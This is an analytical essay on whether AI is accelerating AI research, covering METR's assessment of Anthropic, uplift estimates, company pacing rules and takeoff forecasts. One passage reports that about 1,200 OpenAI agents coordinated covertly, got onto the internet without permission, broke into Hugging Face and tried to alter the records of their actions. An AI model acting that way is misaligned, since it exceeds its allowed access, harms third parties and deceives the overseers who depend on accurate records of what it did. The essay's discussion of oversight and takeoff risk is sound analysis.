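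A one-time jump combined with a steeper trend is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump with Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Because the jump would bring progress forward only once, the continuing acceleration would be smaller than METR's main figure.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, that share means AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause.

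People still do the most important work. METR found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Most of the acceleration therefore seems to come from people working with AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying that it could help other developers speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague without this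 conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower. Benzinga (2026) reported that, in its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

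### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result to the uplift needed to produce it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She starts by assuming that AI has roughly doubled the growth rate of effective compute.

Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so the whole acceleration has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply a share s of progress, doubling the overall growth rate requires them to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before. That is three times as fast if s is one half, and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because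 the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and experiment compute are about equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, the pace of research rises with the square root of the uplift to researchers' labour. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, that uplift would have to be 4 to 9.

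Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The company's ordinary growth in staff and chips was enough to keep up the old pace, but keeping up a faster pace requires research effort to grow faster too. Human staff numbers are not growing much faster, so AI has to make up the difference, and uplift must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, which she stresses is very uncertain.

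A tenfold uplift is as if each researcher could think, read, type and do everything else ten times as fast, which is a bigger gain than having ten times as many staff. Cotra notes that the figure is close to the 12 in Anthropic's polls.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because small changes to the assumptions change the answer a lot. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, the first two steps give an uplift of about 5.5 to 8. If it is 1.4 times as fast, they give only about 2.6 to 3.2, which is close to what Kwa inferred from the amount of code. Kwa's figures also imply that overall progress is only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, less than METR's main estimate, because research that is 1.77 times as fast speeds up only the algorithmic part. However, his data on code are from the spring, and AI may have become considerably more useful by October.

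The last step matters even more. Suppose that λ and β are both 1 in the innovation equation, that algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, that labour and compute are equally important, and that everything except uplift grows as before. The table shows the uplift then needed to sustain faster algorithmic progress.

| Time since the acceleration began | Algorithms improve twice as fast | Algorithms improve three times as fast |
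|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4× | 9× |
| 3 months | 7× | 27× |
| 6 months | 12× | 81× |
| 12 months | 36× | 729× |

The largest of these numbers are not believable, so at least one assumption must be wrong if algorithms have been improving that fast for long. AI may have become the main cause only recently, as METR's account of late 2025 suggests. Research may have become more productive for another reason, such as the discovery that reinforcement learning worked well on many tasks. Labour may also count for more than half of research effort. Cotra is right that uplift must exceed the gain in overall progress if compute has not sped up, but METR's result does not show whether uplift is nearer 3 or 10.

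### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Doubling the pace of progress once does not mean that it will keep speeding up. For that, each improvement in AI has to bring about a further improvement at least as large, with no growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three elasticities:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

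They estimate the return to research, r, at 1 and the last term at 6.5. A value of 6.5 means that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the ECI. A one-point rise therefore takes an efficiency gain of roughly 15 per cent, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last, as Claude Opus 4.8 does over Opus 4.7, and this raises research effort by 15 per cent. With r at 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about 15 per cent more than it otherwise would. That adds 15 × 0.065, or roughly one more point, which is just enough to sustain the loop. If a point adds less than 15 per cent to research effort, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

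To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If the uplift is fourfold, as the staff estimated, each point added about 9 per cent, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues consider even this too high, because the staff probably overestimated and because labour is only part of research effort.

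A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9 per cent a point, each improvement leads to about 0.56 of a further improvement. This figure, Yudkowsky's k, is well above Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2. Under the earlier formula for tools that help their users, algorithmic progress would settle at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times its pace without the loop. If research effort rises only with the square root of uplift, k is about 0.28 and progress would settle at about 1.4 times that pace. In both cases, progress would stay faster only while the company kept adding staff and chips.

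METR's finding is consistent with a loop that cannot yet sustain itself. METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving its models while its workforce and chip stock are growing, and it attributes part of the acceleration to causes other than AI. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop could keep speeding up without that growth. They also averaged the gain per point since February 2025, so their estimate would barely reflect a recent increase.

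There may have been such an increase. If uplift rose from 4 in the spring to 10 in October, the gain per point would have been above the threshold unless models improved by more than about six points in that time, or three if labour is only half of research effort. But the figure of 4 is probably too high, and the figure of 10 depends on Cotra's assumptions.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, went through the loop similarly. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed. He also thinks research effort produces somewhat more progress than he expected, because part of the acceleration came from advances such as reinforcement learning. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to put more weight on this second explanation, since the acceleration must have had some cause.

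He is less sure about the link from labour to total research effort. A doubling of the pace of progress without faster growth in compute counts against the view that extra labour is useless without more experiments, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. How much this rules out depends on the size of the speed-up. If labour and compute are equally important and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the pace of research. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, algorithms must improve 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast, which is above that limit. If the true figure is 1.4, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the company could already be close to the limit.

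Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much each gain in AI capability helps researchers. Whenever a company finished a new model, it could give the model to some of its teams a few weeks before the others and compare their progress.

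## How far can companies, investors and governments set the speed?

The equations in the earlier sections mostly leave out decisions. A company decides how many of its chips to use for research, how much of that research to leave to agents, and when a new model may start work on the next one. Investors and governments can influence or overrule those decisions.

### Dividing the chips

A hypothetical company uses 20 per cent of its chips for research, 30 per cent for training and 50 per cent to serve customers. If it moved half of the chips that serve customers to research, it could run 2.25 times as many agents and experiments. If λ is 1, its algorithms would at first improve 2.25 times as fast. This is within the range of two to three times by which Cotra estimates AI has sped up progress so far.

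The company also has to divide its research chips between agents and experiments. If AI does all the research labour, and labour and compute matter equally, research output is proportional to √(a × e), where a is the share of those chips that runs agents and e is the share that runs experiments. An even split produces the most research. A company that gave 90 per cent to agents would get only 60 per cent as much as it would from an even split. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research spending, because good estimates of r depend on that information.

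Taking chips away from customers is expensive. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Trusting agents with research

Managers also decide how closely people check the agents' work. Suppose a project takes a person ten days and an agent one day. If a person then spends a day checking the result, the project takes two days, and the speed-up falls from tenfold to fivefold. Even if the agent worked instantly, the day of checking would limit the speed-up to tenfold, an example of Amdahl's law.

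Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident that gives companies good reason to check what their AI systems do. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A company could have other AI systems do the checking, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

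Anthropic has recently made several decisions that slow its own progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others are now following. It has also delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says no incident prompted the delay.

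### Waiting before a new model builds the next

Anthropic also announced in November that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when each generation of models takes less time to build. If a generation takes 90 days, six generations take 540 days, and adding a 60-day wait to each raises the total to 900. If AI shortened each generation to 10 days, the same wait would raise the total from 60 days to 420, and the company would spend 360 of those days waiting.

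| Days to build each generation | Six generations, no wait | With 14-day waits | With 60-day waits | With 60-day waits, if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 540 | 624 | 900 | about 750 |
| 30 | 180 | 264 | 540 | about 360 |
| 10 | 60 | 144 | 420 | about 200 |

The middle columns treat the wait as idle time, but a company can carry on with its older models. For the last column, suppose that each generation doubles algorithmic efficiency (A), that λ and β are both 1, and that AI does all the research, using only models that are at least w days old. Then:

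dA/dt = m · A(t − w)

Here m is the growth rate without a wait. Growth settles at the rate g that satisfies:

g = m · e^(−gw)

With 10-day generations, a 60-day wait then makes progress take about 3.4 times as long instead of seven times. That is still a much larger slowdown than with 90-day generations, where progress takes 1.4 times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest. It also stops the generation time from shrinking towards zero, so growth could not reach infinity in finite time.

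In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculated how much time Anthropic's rule would gain. If six more generations lead to AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each generation delays that point by 84 days. Häggström assumed that no progress happens during the waits. If older models keep working during them, as in the last column of the table, the delay is only about 45 to 55 days.

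The details of a rule could weaken it further. Amodei's proposed law covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might never trigger a wait if it makes many small improvements. Anthropic's rule lets a new model do safety and security work immediately, but that work can be hard to separate from capability research. For example, a method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them better research assistants.

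### Three types of intelligence explosion

These decisions mostly affect research on software, which a company can do with the chips it already has. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds two other feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips. In the other, AI and robots build more of them, which includes mining the materials and building the factories. The essay combines the loops into three types of explosion:

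| Type | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers | About three months to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | AI researchers and chip researchers | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | All of these, and the workers who produce chips | Years to build factories | 90% | 10²³-fold |

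The figures are very rough. The chances are for what would happen after full automation without human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict. The growth figure for a full-stack explosion assumes that all the energy is captured on Earth.

Forethought expects AI companies to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and the companies have direct access to their own procedures. Chip research involves more varied tasks and physical experiments. Its specialists work at other firms, such as the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the machine maker ASML, and often pass on their skills from master to apprentice. An AI company would need those firms' cooperation to get data on this work. Chip production would probably come last, because it also needs advanced robots.

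Different people would therefore have the power to slow each of the three types of explosion. A software explosion could happen inside one company, where only its managers, owners and government may be able to intervene. An AI-technology explosion would probably also need firms in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would involve far more of the economy, and might favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser regulation.

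In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories. In the earlier 17-month example, algorithmic efficiency would grow a thousandfold in about a year and a half. After that, the speed of progress would again depend on suppliers and builders, unless AI and robots had already taken over their work.

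In another scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough to make progress accelerate. A full-stack explosion then begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up until effective compute doubles within months or less. People outside the AI companies would have much longer to react.

### Who pays for the chips

Until robots can build chip factories, a company that wants more compute has to pay for it. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster during the surge of 2023.

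The number of agents those chips can run is growing faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year and its computing capacity 2.6-fold. If one company's chips improved at the same rates, it could run 4.6 times as many agents after a year without better software, but its compute for experiments would grow much less.

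Revenue pays for more chips, and with more chips a company can serve more customers and build better models, which bring in more revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent one data centre and part of another. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives the company's spending on compute and infrastructure as $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year.

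AI companies' use of compute can't grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's total tripled, they would be using all of it in about five and a half years. If the total grew only 2.6-fold a year, it would take less than four years.

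Training compute could then keep growing fourfold a year only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. This spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. The speed of AI progress would then depend on whether ordinary businesses found AI useful enough to pay for. Cotra assumes that algorithms supply half to two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, so if training compute stopped growing, that growth would immediately fall by a third to a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because experiments also need compute.

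Investors would have less control over a software explosion, but they could still matter because a company that used all its chips for research would lose its income from customers and still have to pay for the chips. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, 17 months of compute would cost about $57 billion. That is a lot for one company to raise, but much less than the industry spends on chips and data centres each year. Investors who expected the research to succeed might well provide the money.

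Investors can also discourage delays. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of investor pressure to release models. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month, and they rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that the short wait did not alarm shareholders.

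### Can one company slow down alone?

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay to Anthropic's next model is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the waiting-time example, a company three months ahead of a rival that never waits loses its lead in the second generation if each wait lasts the full 60 days, and in the seventh if each lasts 14 days.

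A law that applied to all American companies would remove this disadvantage at home. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they waited 60 days per generation and Chinese companies did not wait, they would lose that lead in three to six generations. This probably overstates the risk, because China has far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

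Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore asks for legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block release and further training. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. A waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The law would also block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had kept up.

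Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but thinks it can also spread good safety practices, because competitors copy whatever attracts staff and customers.

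After Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning that competition. Rules that companies can drop when they become burdensome do little to slow development, and Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment.

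Many people inside the companies want governments to be able to slow AI progress. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warned that automated research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

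### What governments can control

The US government has already delayed some releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

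Release controls show that a government can act within days, but they would slow an intelligence explosion only indirectly. A company can often keep using an unreleased model for its own research, and may have more chips for that research while customers wait. It would earn less, so its research might slow later, when it had less money for new chips. The same applies to Anthropic's recent decision to pause general releases of new frontier models until it has better protection against misuse. A waiting period on internal research would affect the software loop directly.

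Such a rule would be harder to enforce because outsiders can't easily see how a company uses its models. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider independent testing before internal use, closer oversight of data centres, and limits on how fast capability can increase. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre and to verify that other countries are keeping an agreement. They warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.

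Governments can also speed up AI progress. If a country expects an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, it has a reason to support its own companies and resist delays. Chan and colleagues add that rivals might threaten or take pre-emptive action. Agreements could reduce this pressure, but they need some trust and a way to check compliance. The United States and China have taken a small step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

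### Does AI have to wait for society?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that AI transforms an economy only through adoption, which is likely to take decades because it can go only as fast as human institutions change.

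One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. They also argue that AI has to learn many tasks from experience in the real world, where mistakes can do serious harm. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to spend years gathering experience on real roads. Laws and professional standards slow adoption further in fields where errors can kill people.

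The slow gains from electric motors and early computers support this argument, which gives good reason to doubt that a rapid laboratory advance would immediately transform hospitals or factories. The argument is less convincing as a limit on AI research itself, which can speed up before any customer adopts the results. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their research systems internally first, so research could become largely automated without outsiders noticing.

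Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the company still needs customers to pay for its chips. This is true of growth that depends on more compute, so adoption could limit AI-technology and full-stack explosions. Adoption would limit a software explosion less if it lasted only a year or two, because investors could pay for the chips in the meantime. How much adoption limits the speed of AI progress therefore depends largely on how much a company can improve its AI through better software while its stock of chips stays nearly fixed.

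Some effects on society might not depend on adoption either. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine. Slow institutions could therefore delay many of the benefits of an intelligence explosion more than its dangers.

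## How do forecasts of takeoff change when people are counted?

Forecasting a takeoff means estimating when AI will take over AI research and how fast progress will go after that. Published forecasts differ widely on both, largely because they make different assumptions about how long people stay involved and what still limits progress once they have left.

### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

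In AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI progresses from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* first estimates how long the present human workforce would take to get from each milestone to the next through better software alone. It then divides each estimate by a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up research at that stage.

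For example, the group guessed that people would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. At a constant 25 times the human pace, this step would take nine months. But the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the step, and if it grows by the same percentage with each unit of work, the step takes less than four months. People would need 95 years for the next step, to superintelligence. On the same calculation, that step takes about two months as the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000.

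These estimates are measured by how long the research would take people, although people are no longer needed to do it. The human times are guesses about work that nobody has done. The 80 per cent interval for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and for the 95-year estimate from 2.4 to a million years.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that the slowest part of the research could hold back the rest. The definitions answer part of this objection, because an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher can also do whatever task would otherwise have been the bottleneck. But one task that is hard to automate could put off that milestone for years, so the bottleneck would delay the start of full automation instead of slowing what follows.

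The AI Futures Project replaced this method in December 2025 with its *AI Futures Model*. In the new model, takeoff starts with an automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The next milestone is an AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner, but the company soon runs short of chips for them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so the group expects it to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion.

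With the median assumptions of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 in the old model and in December 2031 in the new one. The group divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| The company's staff and compute grow more slowly | 1 year |
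| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| Other new estimates | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from correcting a mistake about how faster researchers affect progress. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled research output, software would permanently improve twice as fast. It left out that ideas get harder to find, which makes the speedup fade.

The new model also made a fast takeoff less likely. In the median case, if only research taste improved after full automation, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. Lifland put the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence at 30 per cent within one year and 60 per cent within three. The model's figure for three years was 43 per cent, but it leaves out AI's effects on chip production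 and the wider economy.

### Starting after people have left

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that, once AI can do all AI research, there is about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would fit in more than ten years.

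Their answer depends on how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, on the returns to research effort (r), and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson estimated the limits partly by asking people how much more efficient software could become than the brain, and considers these figures especially speculative.

Unlike Davidson's 2023 model of a gradual handover, this forecast does not include people. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the same point and explicitly assumes that companies pursue their short-term interests and that nobody coordinates to slow progress. A reader who thinks full automation is decades away, or that governments would intervene, could therefore accept the 60 per cent figure and still not expect an explosion soon.

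The AI Futures Project also criticises Davidson and Houlden for converting better AI into a larger number of parallel workers, and prefers to measure the quality of research taste. The choice of unit matters if, as Trammell argues, a field can use only a limited number of workers at once.

### What forecasters expected

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. Both groups estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

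The two groups' forecasts were closer when METR asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, with medians of 20.5 and 18 per cent. Success at day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected it by 2027. The first group thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then, evidently because they thought something besides the shortage of researchers would limit progress.

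The groups disagreed even more about the effects on society. The survey covered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median forecast for each event was above 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when the groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such events, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to slow the adoption of AI.

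Eighteen people are a very small sample, and on some questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. They may also have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three AI tests.

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. One year at twice the earlier pace does not settle the question, which requires two years at three times the earlier pace. The last period that can count starts in January 2027.

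### Checking forecasts against 2026

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Todd gives the reasoning behind such a figure in a spring essay, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Greenblatt thought that AI had made researchers' labour about 1.6 times as productive, and Todd calculated that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar result. The 1.6-fold productivity gain makes research 1.3 times as fast, and if algorithms supply half to two-thirds of progress, overall progress is 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

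How far Greenblatt's forecast missed depends on which of METR's estimates is right. On the main estimate, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, well above his range. On the lower estimate, which includes other developers' models, the figure is about 1.3, at the top of his range, if AI's share of the acceleration is the same.

Forecasters had also misjudged which tasks AI would do well. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher recalls expecting AI to handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. The actual figure seemed to be about 20 times.

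The AI Futures Project had been moving its dates earlier since the spring. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead then tried extrapolating coding uplift in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), assuming that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 in August, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. On those guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months.

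If Cotra's tenfold uplift also applied to coding in October, the gain was already 9 and would reach 19 in about five months. A different estimate of how much AI helps people now can therefore move the forecast start of takeoff by a year, even if the theory of what happens afterwards stays the same.

METR's report had this kind of effect. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

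Most of Lifland and colleagues' methods give a date in 2027 without assuming an intelligence explosion. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic's capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 29 a year since. At the current rate, progress that used to take two years takes about one, even without further acceleration. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste linearly gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extrapolating the staff's own estimates of uplift gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues let further automation speed up research, and use only the runs of their model that match the 1.7, the median is February 2027.

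They also calculate that the acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027. This November figure compares only the speed-up due to AI and relies on METR's estimate for one company. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) used a broader measure that combined many quantities. In February it found progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75 per cent.

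Evidence from one company is enough to show that progress at the frontier can run well above its earlier pace, and AI 2027 is itself about a single leading company. But evidence from one company can't show that the whole field has accelerated. Todd noted in the spring that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's capability index, so part of its fast rise might have been catching up, which a company can do only once. One doubling also doesn't show how soon the next will come.

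### Cotra's year and Naam's doubts

Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound. If Anthropic's researchers can now do in a month what used to take them far longer, they will build the next models sooner, and those models will speed them up further. What she calls a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In this forecast, people are still doing research, but the extra speed comes from AI.

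The result depends on how the pace of progress responds to progress already made, which can't be determined from a single doubling. Suppose, for example, that the pace has doubled after two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The table shows how much progress would follow, measured in the same units.

| How the pace responds | Next 12 months | Next 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 2 years | 4 years |
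| Each ordinary year's progress adds the same amount to it | 2.6 years | 6.9 years |
| Each ordinary year's progress raises it by the same percentage | 3.4 years | Infinite after 17 months |

If the doubling took only one ordinary year's worth of progress, the scenario in the last row would reach infinity in about nine months, close to Cotra's figure. All these futures are consistent with the same doubling, and they would still be hard to tell apart six months from now.

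Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly argues that small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He would still be surprised not to see something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2018 thought a slow takeoff was more likely, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

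Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had reached a similar date in May without METR's evidence. His *Automating AI Research* put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent. He doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks that most progress comes from scaling up a working system and fixing what breaks. On this view, AI's lack of human inventiveness would slow its self-improvement but not prevent it.

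Ramez Naam made the opposing case in an essay published six weeks before METR's report. He expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies but sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so AI may have to get better at research just to prevent a slowdown. The economics writer Noah Smith, who introduced the essay, was agnostic and doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

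METR's figures are the best evidence so far against Naam's estimate that AI now speeds up progress by at most about 25 per cent. METR's main estimate implies about 70 per cent, which would put k, the further improvement that each improvement produces, at roughly 0.4 instead of 0.1 to 0.2. Naam's number looks too low, unless the lower estimates of the acceleration are right. But a k of 0.4 is still well below 1, so this doesn't overturn his conclusion that the loop could not yet sustain itself. Cotra's forecast depends on the loop becoming much stronger soon.

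### The forecasts side by side

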